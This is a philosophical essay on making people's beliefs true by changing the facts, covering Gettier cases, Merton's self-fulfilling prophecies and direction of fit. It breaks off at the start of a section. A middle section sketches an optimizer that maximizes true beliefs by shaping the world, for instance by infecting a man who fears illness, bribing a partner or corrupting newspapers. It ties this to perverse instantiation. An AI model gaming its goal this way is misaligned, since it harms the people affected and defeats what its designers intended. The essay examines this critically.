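# Making people's beliefs true by changing the world

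## Two ways to make a belief true

A belief is true when it matches the facts. If someone holds a false belief, either she can change her mind or the facts can change to match what she already thinks. Whether the second way gives her knowledge is a question for epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, but much of the relevant material comes from other fields. Since the 1940s, sociologists have studied beliefs that become true because people hold them. More recently, people who work on automated prediction have found the same effect in credit scores, crime forecasts and medical prognoses.

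Suppose Ana believes that the café on her street opens at eight, but it opens at nine. Her mistake is understandable, because she relied on an old leaflet with the café's former hours. A friend who has checked the real hours wants to help her. He can tell her, and she will change her belief. Or he can say nothing to her and persuade the owner to open at eight from tomorrow.

When the friend tells Ana when the café opens, he is *informing* her, which means changing her belief to match the facts. His visit to the owner is *world-shaping*, because it changes the facts to match what she already believes. Either way, Ana goes to bed with a true belief about when the café opens. World-shaping even looks like the kinder choice, since she gets her coffee an hour sooner.

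The comparison has to be made the night before, when the owner has already changed the hours and Ana is right, though she has only her leaflet to go on. Once she reaches the café at eight o'clock, she can see for herself that it is open, along with whatever the friend held back.

### Why being right is not enough

Philosophers have long denied that a true belief is always knowledge. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates points out that a jury can reach the correct verdict through persuasion or hearsay without knowing what happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives a simpler example. A dealer asks Dylan to name the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck. Dylan picks the jack of hearts because he is fond of jacks, and he believes that he is right. The top card is the jack of hearts, but Dylan had only a one in 32 chance of being right and did not know what the card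 was.

The usual remedy was to add a third condition, so that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) showed in three pages that these conditions are still too weak. He assumed only that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that if she deduces a further claim from a justified belief, she is justified in believing that claim too. Someone can therefore reason correctly from a justified but false belief and reach a true conclusion by accident.

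A justified true belief can fall short of knowledge even when no inference is involved. In a version of a case told in Pritchard's (2012) *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Roddy looks into a field, sees what looks like a sheep, and comes to believe that there is a sheep in the field. He is looking at a sheep-shaped object (in Roderick Chisholm's original, a dog disguised as a sheep), but a real sheep is standing behind it, out of his sight. His eyesight is good, he has no reason for suspicion, and his belief is true, yet hardly any epistemologist would say that he knows there is a sheep in the field. Such cases are called Gettier cases, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that, after hundreds of articles, philosophers still do not agree on what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief.

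Ana's situation on the night before resembles Roddy's. Her leaflet, like the sheep-shaped object, gives her a decent reason for her belief but has nothing to do with why the belief is now true. The owner's new hours, like the hidden sheep, make the belief true. But the sheep was behind the object by chance, whereas the café opens at eight *because* Ana thinks it does. Had she believed that it opened at half past seven, the friend would have asked the owner to open then.

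That makes it hard to say that Ana is merely lucky. Pritchard holds that people rely on two separate intuitions when they deny that someone knows something. One is that a knower's success is not luck, and the other is that it comes from the knower's own cognitive ability. He separates them with a case in which an unseen helper keeps adjusting a room's temperature to match a broken thermometer. Ana's friend plays much the same role as this helper.

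Telling Ana something doesn't guarantee that she knows it, either. If the friend had only guessed nine o'clock and told her that, her belief would have been true but based on a guess. It is fairer to compare world-shaping with being told by a friend who has looked at the sign on the door.

### Who does the changing

In the café case, a third party changes the fact without the believer seeing, and the believer contributes only the belief. Such cases look quite different depending on who changes the fact.

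Sometimes the believer makes the belief true. A patient who thinks she has received a painkiller may feel less pain, even if the syringe held no painkiller. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes how researchers measure how much the belief itself contributes. They give one group of patients a painkiller openly and give a second group the same drug through an intravenous drip without their noticing. Because both groups get the same drug, any difference in pain comes from the belief. A belief can have this kind of effect without being announced to anyone. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the private thought "I'm confident", which can make the person who thinks it more confident.

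Sometimes the forecaster is the one who makes the forecast come true. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) discuss doctors who use neurological tests to predict that a patient in a coma will have a poor outcome, meaning death or a severe disorder of consciousness. Given that prognosis and the patient's interests, they withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The prognosis was correct and might have been correct anyway, but withdrawing life support removed the chance to find out. King and Mertens stress that nobody involved need be confused about what is going on, and that nobody wanted the bad outcome for its own sake. A forecaster whose pay or training depended on its accuracy score would have a motive to bring about the predicted outcome, which these doctors lack. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, a 2025 paper,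 criticizes researchers on bias and discrimination in predictive systems for having so far paid little attention to the ethical problems of predictions that influence their own outcomes.

Some forecasts that seem to come true in this way change only a record. Suppose a computer system marks a district as a likely crime "hotspot" and the police send extra patrols. The officers notice and record more offences than they otherwise would have, so the recorded crime rate goes up, though the residents may be behaving exactly as before. King and Mertens point out that whether the forecast fulfilled itself depends on what it was a forecast of. The patrols made it true if it was about recorded crime, but not if it was about how much crime people commit. Biggs similarly insists that the thing believed must really come about, and that a believer who merely sees what he expected to see is a case of confirmation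 bias. If a friend had repainted the sign to read "8:00" while the door stayed locked until nine, that would not have made Ana right.

And sometimes a crowd does it, with nobody in charge.

### Merton's bank

The crowd case gave the subject its best-known term, which comes from Merton (1948). *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* asks readers to imagine the Last National Bank in 1932, a flourishing business under a president named Cartwright Millingville. One Wednesday morning Millingville notices two dozen men from the local steel plant and mattress factory queuing at the tellers' windows, though they are not usually paid until Saturday. They have heard a false rumour that the bank is insolvent. No bank, however sound, keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, and as the queue lengthens, it worries people who were not worried an hour earlier. By the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent,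 although nobody in the queue wanted that and each person was only trying to get his own money out.

Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, started from a remark by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas, that when people define a situation as real, it has real consequences. Many false beliefs have consequences, but the depositors' belief about the bank made itself true. Merton thought this was peculiar to human affairs, since astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet have no effect on its path.

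His definition starts with "a false definition of the situation", which evokes new behaviour that makes "the originally false conception come true". Besides the public example, he gave a private one of a student who is so convinced he will fail an examination that he worries instead of studying, and then fails.

Merton was most troubled by what happens afterwards. He warned that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the very beginning. Whoever spread the rumour on Wednesday can point to the bank's closed doors on Friday, even though the bank was solvent at the time and would have gone on for years if people had left it alone. Merton called this kind of confirmation "specious validity", and he thought it was the reason such errors last.

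Merton's examples went beyond banks. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed Black workers were natural strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and barred from the unions took jobs from employers whose regular staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as proof. Merton reported that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers. If a natural disposition had caused the strikebreaking, admitting Black workers should not have ended it. This is a rough natural experiment, and Merton gave no figures for it, but it is the right sort of evidence because it shows what happens to the fact when people stop acting on the belief.

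Biggs is less persuaded by another of Merton's examples, in which white Americans underfunded Black schools because they believed Black pupils were inferior, then cited the results as proof. He suspects that hatred and fear were the main reasons for the underfunding and that the belief was a rationalization. If so, changing the belief alone would not have produced equal schools, and the example falls outside the definition.

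Merton also reported that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s. In the four years around the crash of 1929, the average was 2,276. In the twelve years after the government set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, it was 28. These figures don't separate the effect of the insurance from the effects of the other laws or of anything else that changed in those years. But they fit Merton's view that public education campaigns seldom break the circle and that changes to institutions can.

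His cure resembles the problem it solves. Deposit insurance prevents a panic by changing the facts so that a depositor who believes her money is safe is correct. Unlike Ana's friend, who told her nothing, the insurer has to act openly, because insurance that depositors had never heard of would not stop them from queuing to withdraw their money.

### Does the belief have to start out false?

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first, but later writers have dropped that requirement. Biggs replaces "false" with "false or arbitrary" because in some cases there is no settled fact beforehand for the belief to get wrong. For example, police who expect violence attack an unruly crowd, and the crowd fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable before the police arrived, but easier to say that people would have gone home quietly if the police had held back.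 So Biggs asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, rather than whether the belief was true at the start.

King and Mertens loosen the definition further. Suppose a teacher expects a pupil to do well and so sets her harder work, and the pupil rises to it and succeeds. Even if the pupil would have found other motivation and succeeded without the teacher's expectation, King and Mertens count the prediction as self-fulfilling, because the teacher's reliance on it actually produced the success. On their account, a prediction can be self-fulfilling without any false claim becoming true. The LessWrong page has a still looser definition, under which a prophecy qualifies if making it raises the chance of the outcome.

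The same change can be made to the café case. Suppose the café is new and its owner has not yet decided on its hours. Ana assumes it will open at eight, as cafés in the area tend to, and the friend persuades the owner to choose eight. Ana was never wrong, because the hours had not yet been decided, but her position on the night before opening is just as puzzling as it was with the leaflet.

Biggs adds a condition that bears more closely on Ana's case. He argues that in a self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some of the people involved must think that the belief followed the fact when the fact followed the belief. He doesn't count British drivers keeping to the left, because they understand that they do so because they expect everyone else to. Ana would misread the order of events, because when she finds the café open at eight, she will suppose that it always opened at eight and that the leaflet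 was up to date. She will be in the position of Merton's prophet, although she made no prophecy and did nothing wrong.

If Ana is helped in the second way, most people who were told the whole story would probably hesitate to say that on the night before she *knows* when the café opens. They then have to explain what she lacks, since she has a true belief and a reason for it. It is hard to say she is right only by luck, because her friend has gone to such trouble to make sure that she is right. Someone who cares only whether she is right about the café will say that the second way leaves nothing out, and will count the hour saved in its favour.

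## How an optimizer would choose between correcting beliefs and changing facts

Ana's friend had one person to help and one café to think about. The choice looks different to an *optimizer* working on a large scale. An optimizer is any agent or system that selects actions to raise a stated measure, such as a charity, a government department or a computer program. Here, the measure is the number of true beliefs that people hold.

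Counting people's true beliefs has some basis in epistemology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, many epistemologists sympathize with the idea that rules about what to believe are justified by helping people reach accurate beliefs. But the count leaves out how each belief came to be true. Informing someone and changing the world to fit what they already believe both add one true belief, so the optimizer does whichever is easier.

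Suppose that correcting one person about the café's hours takes 1 unit of effort, and getting the owner to change the hours takes 50. If 10 people wrongly believe that the café opens at eight, informing them all takes 10 units, so the optimizer informs them. If 1,000 people believe it, informing them all would take 1,000 units, so the optimizer gets the owner to open at eight. In general, if *n* people share an error, correcting each of them takes *c* units of effort, and changing the fact takes *F* units, the optimizer changes the fact whenever *n* × *c* is greater than *F*.

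### Widespread errors and stubborn ones

So the more people share an error, the more likely the optimizer is to make it true, if it has to reach people one at a time. A notice on the café door might take 5 units and reach everybody who walks past. If they all read and believed it, the optimizer would have no reason to change the opening hours. But some people don't read notices, and others will keep picking up the error from wherever the first thousand got it.

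The software company Soundslice faced a choice of this kind. Its sheet music scanner turns photographs of printed music into something users can listen to and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes how people began uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music in keyboard characters. ChatGPT had been giving people the false information that Soundslice could play it. The company considered putting disclaimers all over its product, but instead built an importer for ASCII tablature and changed the text in its scanning system to tell people about it.

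Willison (2025) remarks that building the feature was easier than convincing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to stop the chatbot from inventing it. As long as the source of an error keeps running, someone has to correct each newly misinformed person, whereas Soundslice had to build the feature only once. The café example leaves out this repeated work. Soundslice was not trying to maximize true beliefs, however. Holovaty says that it was meeting market demand, and that he was happy to add a useful tool but felt forced into it.

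Stubbornness, like a larger number of mistaken people, makes an optimizer more likely to change the fact, because it increases the effort needed to correct beliefs. Suppose one customer trusts his old leaflet over any sign or friend, and correcting him would take 60 units of effort, while changing the café's opening time would take 50. The optimizer would change the opening time for him alone. It would not do so for 49 open-minded customers with the same mistaken belief, because correcting all of them would take less effort than changing the time.

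Active inference, a theory in neuroscience, describes a similar trade-off within a single agent. According to the review *Predictive Coding* (2021), an agent can reduce the gap between its predictions and its sensory input either by updating the predictions or by acting to make the input match them. A fixed prediction works as a target, like the temperature set on a thermostat, and the agent moves to close the gap. *Towards hybrid primary intersubjectivity* (2020), which applies the theory to robotics, concludes that an agent with strong beliefs tends to act on its environment, while an agent with weak beliefs tends to adapt to it. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) points out that the theory formally treats predictions and intentions the same way, although people usually regard them as quite distinct.

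In active inference, an agent acts to make its own predictions come true. The optimizer does the same for other people's beliefs when those beliefs are too hard to change. The man with the leaflet never asked for the café to open earlier and may not want it to.

### Fears count as much as hopes

People also believe things that they want to be false. A man may be convinced that he has a serious illness although his tests are clear. Reassuring him could take dozens of appointments and still fail, while infecting him with one might take an afternoon. A woman may expect her business partner to cheat her. He would need years to prove his honesty, but a single bribe could get him to cheat her. In both cases, changing the facts adds one true belief, as it does when Ana gets her early coffee.

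The optimizer would hardly have to do anything to make Merton's depositors right, because their run on the bank will soon cause the failure they fear. Calming them would mean persuading hundreds of frightened people one by one. The optimizer may even be more likely to make fears come true than hopes, if it is harder to reassure frightened people than to convince hopeful people that they are wrong.

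A designer could subtract points for harm. That might save the man's health, but only because of the penalty, since making him ill would still score higher on the count of true beliefs. A designer who chose the measure because she thinks knowledge is part of a good life would not have intended it to reward making him ill.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this sort of result *perverse instantiation*. In his book *Superintelligence*, he defines it as an AI satisfying the criteria of its goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal" (quoted in Wolf-Brenner, *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*). In one of his examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into constant smiles. *From Croesus to Computers* (2024) compares such cases with much older stories, from many cultures, about people who misinterpret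 a prophecy.

Wolf-Brenner thinks the definition relies too heavily on the word "intentions". People use these systems largely because the systems find solutions nobody had thought of. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its thirty-seventh move in the second game astonished even its creators. They had not intended that move, but it would be odd to call it perverse. Wolf-Brenner also puts much of the blame on vague instructions. If a vegetarian asks for a sandwich without mentioning his diet and gets ham and cheese, he can't fairly accuse the person who made it of violating his intentions.

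Changing the world to make beliefs true can have welcome or unwelcome results. Someone who asked for more true beliefs might be surprised and quite pleased to get a useful new feature in a music program. If he got a wave of illness, he would rightly protest that he had meant something else, but he had asked only that the beliefs be true, without specifying that they should become true by following the facts.

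### Beliefs that world-shaping cannot reach

Some false beliefs about the past can't be made true by changing the world. If Ana believes that the café opened at eight last Tuesday, and it opened at nine, nothing the owner does now can make her belief true. The optimizer could forge the café's records, but that would only give her misleading evidence for a belief that is still false. It has to correct her belief or leave her wrong. A few beliefs that seem to be about the past can still be made true because they depend partly on the future. If a man believes on Monday that he bought the winning lottery ticket on Sunday, someone can still make him right by rigging Tuesday's draw.

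An optimizer cannot make a false mathematical belief true by changing the world. Someone who thinks that 91 is a prime number is wrong because 91 is 7 times 13. An optimizer might get everyone to use the word "prime" differently, so that the sentence "91 is prime" was true, but the sentence would then express a different claim, and the person's original belief would still be false.

Beliefs can also conflict. If Ana thinks that the café opens at eight and Ben thinks that it opens at ten, the owner can't make them both right. The same problem arises with people who were already right, whom the café example left out. Suppose that 1,000 people believe that the café opens at eight, while 400 regulars have read the sign and know that it opens at nine. Moving the opening to eight costs 50 units and makes the regulars wrong, and correcting them costs another 400. The total of 450 units is far less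 than the 1,000 it would cost to inform everyone else, so the optimizer changes the hour and then tells the regulars. With 980 regulars, the change would cost 1,030 units in all, and the optimizer would inform the 1,000 instead. At these costs, the optimizer changes the hour only if the people who are wrong outnumber those who are right by more than 50, and it gives no weight to the regulars' care in checking the sign.

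Some beliefs help to make themselves false. Tal and Silva's *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact* discusses several. In a mild case, voters who are sure their candidate will win are less inclined to vote, which slightly hurts the candidate's chances. An optimizer could make up for this by finding votes elsewhere. But it could not make a person's belief that she has no beliefs true, because she would have at least that one.

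In an example that Tal and Silva adapt from the medieval philosopher John Buridan, even informing the believer fails. Galileo considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If he believes it, it is false. If he believes its denial, and so does not believe the sentence, the sentence is true and his belief is again false. Tal and Silva discuss the philosopher Earl Conee's answer, which is that Galileo should withhold judgement. An optimizer could spare Galileo a false belief by persuading him to do that, but it could not give him a true one.

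Conee also has a case that doesn't rely on a self-referential sentence. In it, human brains contain "N-fibres", which all fire in anyone who first judges that they won't, and in nobody else. A brain scientist who has discovered this asks for the first time whether his own will all fire. Whichever way he judges, he will be wrong. Unlike Galileo's problem, this one depends on an imagined fact about brains. An optimizer that could stimulate the fibres directly could break the connection between judgement and firing and make the scientist's first judgement correct.

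The last of these beliefs concerns the optimizer itself. Few people have considered whether someone is changing cafés to match people's beliefs, but almost everyone would say no if asked. If the measure includes such unspoken beliefs, changing the opening hour to match what 1,000 people believe makes them right about the café but wrong about whether anyone is interfering. The optimizer has used 50 units for no net gain. Telling them about the interference would take another 1,000 units, as many as it would have taken to tell them the original opening hour.

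This deterrent is weaker than it seems, because a general belief that nobody interferes can become false only once. After interfering with the first café, the optimizer can go on to the library and the post office without making that belief any more false.

### The beliefs next door

People seldom hold a belief on its own, so changing a fact to make one belief true can leave related beliefs false. Beliefs about interference are an extreme case of this. Besides her belief about the opening hour, Ana believes that the café has kept the same hours since the leaflet came out and that the owner opens early to catch people on their way to work. Her belief that the hours never changed was false before the friend's visit and is still false after it. Her belief about the owner's reason may be false too, if he opens early only because somebody persuaded him to.

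World-shaping can also make other true beliefs false. Before the change, the baker next door correctly believed that his shop, which opens at half past eight, was the first on the street to open, and the barista's mother correctly believed that her son was still at home at a quarter past eight. Both are now wrong unless somebody tells them. The optimizer could get the baker to open at half past seven, but each repair like this can affect more beliefs. The baker's customers and staff also have beliefs about his hours, and his supplier has a delivery schedule.

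The same thing happened at Soundslice. Building the importer made it true that the program could handle ASCII tablature. But a user who thought ChatGPT had mentioned the feature because it existed was still mistaken, since Soundslice had built it because ChatGPT mentioned it. She was also less likely to find out. Before, her import would have failed, and she would have learned that the chatbot could be wrong about Soundslice. Now the import works, which seems to confirm that the chatbot is a good guide to what Soundslice can do.

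Suppose the optimizer had to make all of a person's beliefs true, including her beliefs about why things are so and how she found out. It could not do this by changing the world alone, because she is bound to have some mistaken beliefs about history or arithmetic, which it can only correct. So it needs to inform her through a source she will listen to. Once it has one, telling her about the café as well takes very little effort compared with the 50 units needed to change the hour.

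Ana's beliefs about her sources of information have the same effect. She thinks that the café's leaflet is up to date, that the clock in the square is right, and that the newspaper would report it if the bridge closed. To make these beliefs true, the optimizer has to make sure that someone updates the leaflet when the hours change and that the newspaper would report a closed bridge. Her sources will then correct most of her mistakes without further help.

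I expect this pressure to be real but incomplete, because it depends on what people think of their sources. If enough people believe that every newspaper lies, the optimizer has a reason to corrupt the newspapers. People who have no opinion about their sources give it no reason to improve them. If the instruction is only that nobody should hold a false belief, the optimizer might do best by leaving people with as few beliefs as possible.

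An optimizer can make a belief that two things always agree true by changing either one to match the other. Suppose Ana trusts the sign on a café door, but believes only one thing about it, that it always agrees with the café's hours. The optimizer can make that true by having someone repaint the sign whenever the owner changes his hours, or by making the owner change his hours whenever someone repaints the sign. The second arrangement leaves her with a false belief only if she also believes that the sign is changed to match the hours, and not the other way round.

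## What direction of fit means and what it can settle

Matching a sign to the hours is different from matching the hours to a sign, and Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives the best-known illustration of the difference. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists end up the same. But suppose the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine. The mistake is in his shopping, and he would hardly correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes, and he should change them.

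Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the man wrote his list himself or got it from his wife. His own list expresses an intention and his wife's is an order, but either way he is supposed to buy what is on it. Philosophers now call the difference between the shopper's list and the detective's a difference in *direction of fit*, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. An attitude's direction of fit depends on whether the attitude or the world should change when the two disagree. A belief, like the detective's list, should change to fit the world, while the world should change to fit an unfulfilled desire or intention.

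Now suppose the detective has written "butter" by mistake, and an assistant, who can see margarine in the basket, quietly swaps the margarine for butter. The notes are now accurate because the assistant has used them as a shopping list. Ana's friend did the same with her belief when he went to see the café's owner. This might suggest that her belief now has the direction of fit of a desire, and that this is why she doesn't know when the café opens. Whether that is right depends on what direction of fit is, which philosophers have explained in two main ways.

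### Which side is at fault

On the normative reading, direction of fit concerns whether the mental state or the world is at fault when the two don't match. The philosopher John Searle, who did most to popularize the term, wrote that a belief has a responsibility, "so to speak", to match the world. Ana can correct a false belief just by changing it, but if she intends to get up early and oversleeps, she can't correct the failure by changing her intention afterwards.

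On Mark Platts's account of direction of fit, beliefs should change to fit the world, and the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, explains why Platts needed the word "crudely". If someone wants to commit murder out of curiosity, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit him.

*Changing direction on direction of fit* (Gregory, 2012) defends a more careful normative account. *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* (Paar, 2025) quotes it as saying that a desire that P is a state which, if P is false, "gives you a subjective reason to make P the case". A subjective reason is roughly a reason from the person's own point of view, and other reasons may outweigh it.

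Ana's attitude is clearly a belief on any of these versions. If the café opens at nine, she has made a mistake and the owner has done nothing wrong. Her belief that it opens at eight gives her no reason to make him open it then.

Lloyd Humberstone tried to explain where these norms come from. He proposed that every belief and every desire comes with a further intention in the background:

- Belief: Intend(not believing *p* / not-*p*)
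- Desire: Intend(*p* / wanting *p*)

The slash means "given that". Someone who believes *p* intends not to believe it, given that it is false. Someone who wants *p* intends *p* to come about, given that she wants it.

Frost objects that people have desires they disown. A man giving up smoking may want a cigarette without intending to have one. Humberstone concedes that "intend" is not quite the right word, but according to Frost he doesn't supply a better one. Frost also finds the account circular, because it explains the direction of fit of belief in terms of intentions, which are supposed to have the opposite direction of fit.

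### What the attitude tends to do

Michael Smith wanted to explain direction of fit without any talk of fault. His dispositional reading, proposed in 1987 and restated in *The Moral Problem* (1994), distinguishes beliefs from desires by how they tend to behave. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to survive such a perception and to dispose the person to bring *p* about. If Ana finds the café shut at a quarter past eight, she will stop believing that it opens at eight. If she had only wanted it to open at eight, she would go on wanting that, and she might complain to the owner.

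In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) explain why Smith chose the awkward phrase "a perception with the content that not *p*". A driver who perceives *that* the road is wet must believe that it is wet, so an account of belief that relied on perceiving-that would be circular. Smith's phrase avoids this because a driver can have a perception with the content that the road is wet and think it an illusion. But then beliefs often persist when, on Smith's account, they should disappear. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle ahead on a hot day has no tendency at all to stop believing that the road is dry.

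Sobel and Copp conclude that Smith faces a dilemma. If the contrary perception has to include a belief, his account is circular, and if it is a mere appearance, many beliefs will persist despite it. Requiring the person to take the appearance as evidence makes the account circular again, because taking something as evidence is itself a belief.

Some desires also fail Smith's test. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are doing well. She really wants them to win, but her desire disappears when she sees them losing. Smith had suggested handling some awkward desires by considering how people would bet. Someone who wants *p* should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with *p* as a prize. Sobel and Copp reply that Sue wants her team to beat its opponents, so a win awarded as a prize would not be what she wanted.

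A defender of Smith can fall back on a looser claim. Smith said only that beliefs *tend* to disappear, and Frost reports that Smith preferred, in a footnote, to talk about whole packages of dispositions. Sobel and Copp would not object to that. They allow that beliefs and desires may differ in many roles, including the inferences people draw from them, and deny only that a single contrast in direction of fit can account for the whole difference.

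These objections matter for the customer who trusts his old leaflet over any sign or friend. If he found the café shut at a quarter past eight, he might decide that the owner had overslept and go on believing that it opens at eight. His attitude survives contrary perceptions, as Smith says a desire does, but it doesn't move him to change the café's hours, so it is still a belief, though one that responds poorly to evidence. An optimizer may have a reason to change the hours because correcting him takes effort, but that doesn't turn his belief into a desire.

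### How much the critics leave standing

Sobel and Copp doubt that the normative reading does any better as a definition. On that reading, a belief should be true, while a desire can be proper even when it is unsatisfied. This already relies on the difference between being true and being satisfied, which is much of what the account was supposed to explain. They also think the reading reverses the order of explanation. In their view, beliefs ought to track the world because of what beliefs are, just as murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing.

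One way to answer both objections is to stop trying to define belief and desire by their direction of fit. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein assume that beliefs and desires exist and use direction of fit only to say what makes a belief or an action good.

Frost thinks the very idea of direction of fit is hopeless. According to that idea, a single relation between mind and world runs one way for beliefs and the opposite way for desires, so the two should differ only in which side has to fit the other. Frost argues that they differ in other ways too. Every belief ought to be true. But in Anscombe's example, a man wants to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be at fault for failing to match his intention.

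Frost also thinks philosophers have misread Anscombe's story. She put the shopper's mistake in his *performance*, so she was comparing belief, a kind of mental state, with action, a kind of event. *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) likewise recommends abandoning the metaphor. Miracchi and Carter argue in *Refitting the mirrors* (2022) that many attitudes and activities are subject to demands in both directions, so acting well involves more than making the world match one's mind.

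Most of this trouble concerns desire. Philosophers who write about direction of fit disagree about whether desires, intentions or choices are the best example of attitudes that the world should fit, but Frost finds that they all agree about belief, and Frost shares their view that a false belief is a mistake. That is enough for Ana's case, since everyone agrees that the café shouldn't be blamed for opening at nine.

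### Ana and her friend as one system

Although Ana has only a belief, she and her friend together behave rather like someone with a desire. If we treat the pair as a single system, it stores one thought, that the café opens at eight. When the friend discovers that it opens at nine, the thought doesn't change, and the system acts to change the café's opening time instead. By Smith's test, the thought looks like a desire.

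But if Ana had walked past the café that afternoon and read the sign, the same thought would have disappeared. What the pair does about a mismatch depends on who notices it. Philosophers use the word *besire* for a single state that works as both a belief and a desire. Frost argues that Smith has not ruled such states out, because a state could tend to disappear when perception contradicts it and still move a person to act while it lasted. Together, Ana and her friend come close to having a besire, since she has the belief and he has the urge to act.

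Humberstone's notation makes it easier to see what the friend contributes. Consider two conditions:

- If *p* is false, Ana does not believe *p*.
- If Ana believes *p*, then *p* is true.

Both rule out only the situation in which Ana believes *p* and *p* is false, so they are logically equivalent, and an optimizer that checks only whether people's beliefs are true cannot distinguish them. They call for different actions only when someone takes one side as given and adjusts the other. The slash in Humberstone's formulas shows which side is given. An ordinary believer takes the facts as given, but Ana's friend takes her belief as given, so his intention is Intend(*p* / Ana believes *p*). This is Humberstone's formula for a desire, with Ana's belief where the formula should have a want.

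Ana does not have half of this desire. Suppose an optimizer infected the man who is convinced that he has a serious illness. It would be acting on his belief just as the friend acts on Ana's, but the man dreads being right and does not even partly want to be ill. The optimizer has its own goal, which is for people to be right, and it uses their beliefs to fill in the details, as the shopper uses his wife's list. Unlike the wife, who meant her list as an order, Ana is not ordering anything and does not know that anyone is acting on her belief.

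### Why the belief matches the fact

If every belief has the same direction of fit, direction of fit cannot show which beliefs are knowledge. Ana's belief would be at fault if it were false, whether her friend had told her the hours or changed them. The same goes for Dylan's belief that the top card is the jack of hearts and for Roddy's belief that there is a sheep in the field. All these beliefs have the direction of fit that a belief should have, but some are not knowledge.

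Someone might try to make the normative reading settle more by raising the standard for belief. Frost suggests that a true belief may still be faulty if it isn't knowledge. Ana's belief might then be faulty after all, but to find out, we would first have to work out whether she knows when the café opens.

Miracchi and Carter quote Timothy Williamson: "In action, world is adapted to mind. In knowledge, mind is adapted to world." "Adapted" can mean either that one side *should* change when the two disagree, or that one side *did* change to make them agree. Only the second meaning separates Ana's case from that of someone whose friend has told her the hours. Read that way, the passage may offer a quicker answer, that Ana doesn't know, because her friend adapted the café to her mind.

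This is better called *direction of explanation*: whether a person believes something because it is so, or it is so because she believes it. Direction of explanation is a relation between a particular belief and a particular fact, and it depends on how they came to match, whereas direction of fit belongs to an attitude and stays the same whatever happens at the café. In Roddy's case, neither the belief nor the sheep's presence explains the other.

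Direction of fit and direction of causation can vary independently. Frost gives the examples of believing that one is a failure, or that a relationship isn't working. Such beliefs often bring about what they represent, but they are still beliefs, and people who hold them would usually be delighted to find that they were false. Frost uses these examples against David Velleman's suggestion that beliefs are caused by what they represent, while choices cause what they represent. In the reverse case, Sue wants the 49ers to win because they are winning, so the fact explains her attitude, but her attitude is still a desire.

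The fact that explains a belief need not be its immediate cause. Frost notes that what happens tomorrow cannot cause a belief today, unless effects can come before their causes. If the friend tells Ana on Monday that the café will open at nine on Tuesday, Tuesday's opening did not cause her belief. The owner's decision explains the opening, and it also explains Ana's belief, through the sign and the friend. When the friend goes to the owner instead, Ana's belief is one of the reasons for the decision.

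Pritchard uses the older term, "direction of fit", for the newer idea of direction of explanation. In his example, a hidden helper adjusts a room's temperature to match a broken thermometer, and Pritchard writes that the beliefs of the man reading it exhibit "the wrong direction of fit with the facts". In Anscombe's sense, their direction of fit is the normal one for beliefs. If the helper fell asleep and the room went cold, the man's belief about the temperature would be false and would need correcting. The helper would also have made a mistake, but in performance, like the shopper. Pritchard's own explanation is that the man's beliefs are correct because of the helper and not because of any ability of the man's own. This concerns direction of explanation because it is a claim about why the beliefs match the facts.

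His case also shows that the definition should be slightly broader. The helper goes by the thermometer, not by what the man thinks, so the room is at 20 degrees because the thermometer shows 20, not because the man believes it is. The man's belief is also explained by the thermometer. Normally a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the room, but here the temperature depends on the reading. So the usual direction of explanation can be reversed between a fact and someone's evidence for it, as well as between the fact and the belief.

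Direction of explanation, unlike direction of fit, identifies what is odd about Ana's position. But a person may still be able to know a fact that holds because of what she herself thinks. Suppose Ana decides tonight to be at the café at eight tomorrow, and so believes that she will be there. If she turns up, it will be because of what she had in mind tonight, and Anscombe held that people can know what they are doing without observing it.

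## What safety, sensitivity and reliability say about beliefs made true by others

If people can know some facts that hold because of what they think, Ana's belief explaining the café's hours isn't enough to show that she doesn't know them. She may instead fail a more familiar test for knowledge. Since the 1970s, philosophers have proposed several tests that don't depend on whether the belief explains the fact or the fact explains the belief. Some concern whether the person would still have been right if things had gone differently, and others how often their way of forming beliefs leads to the truth.

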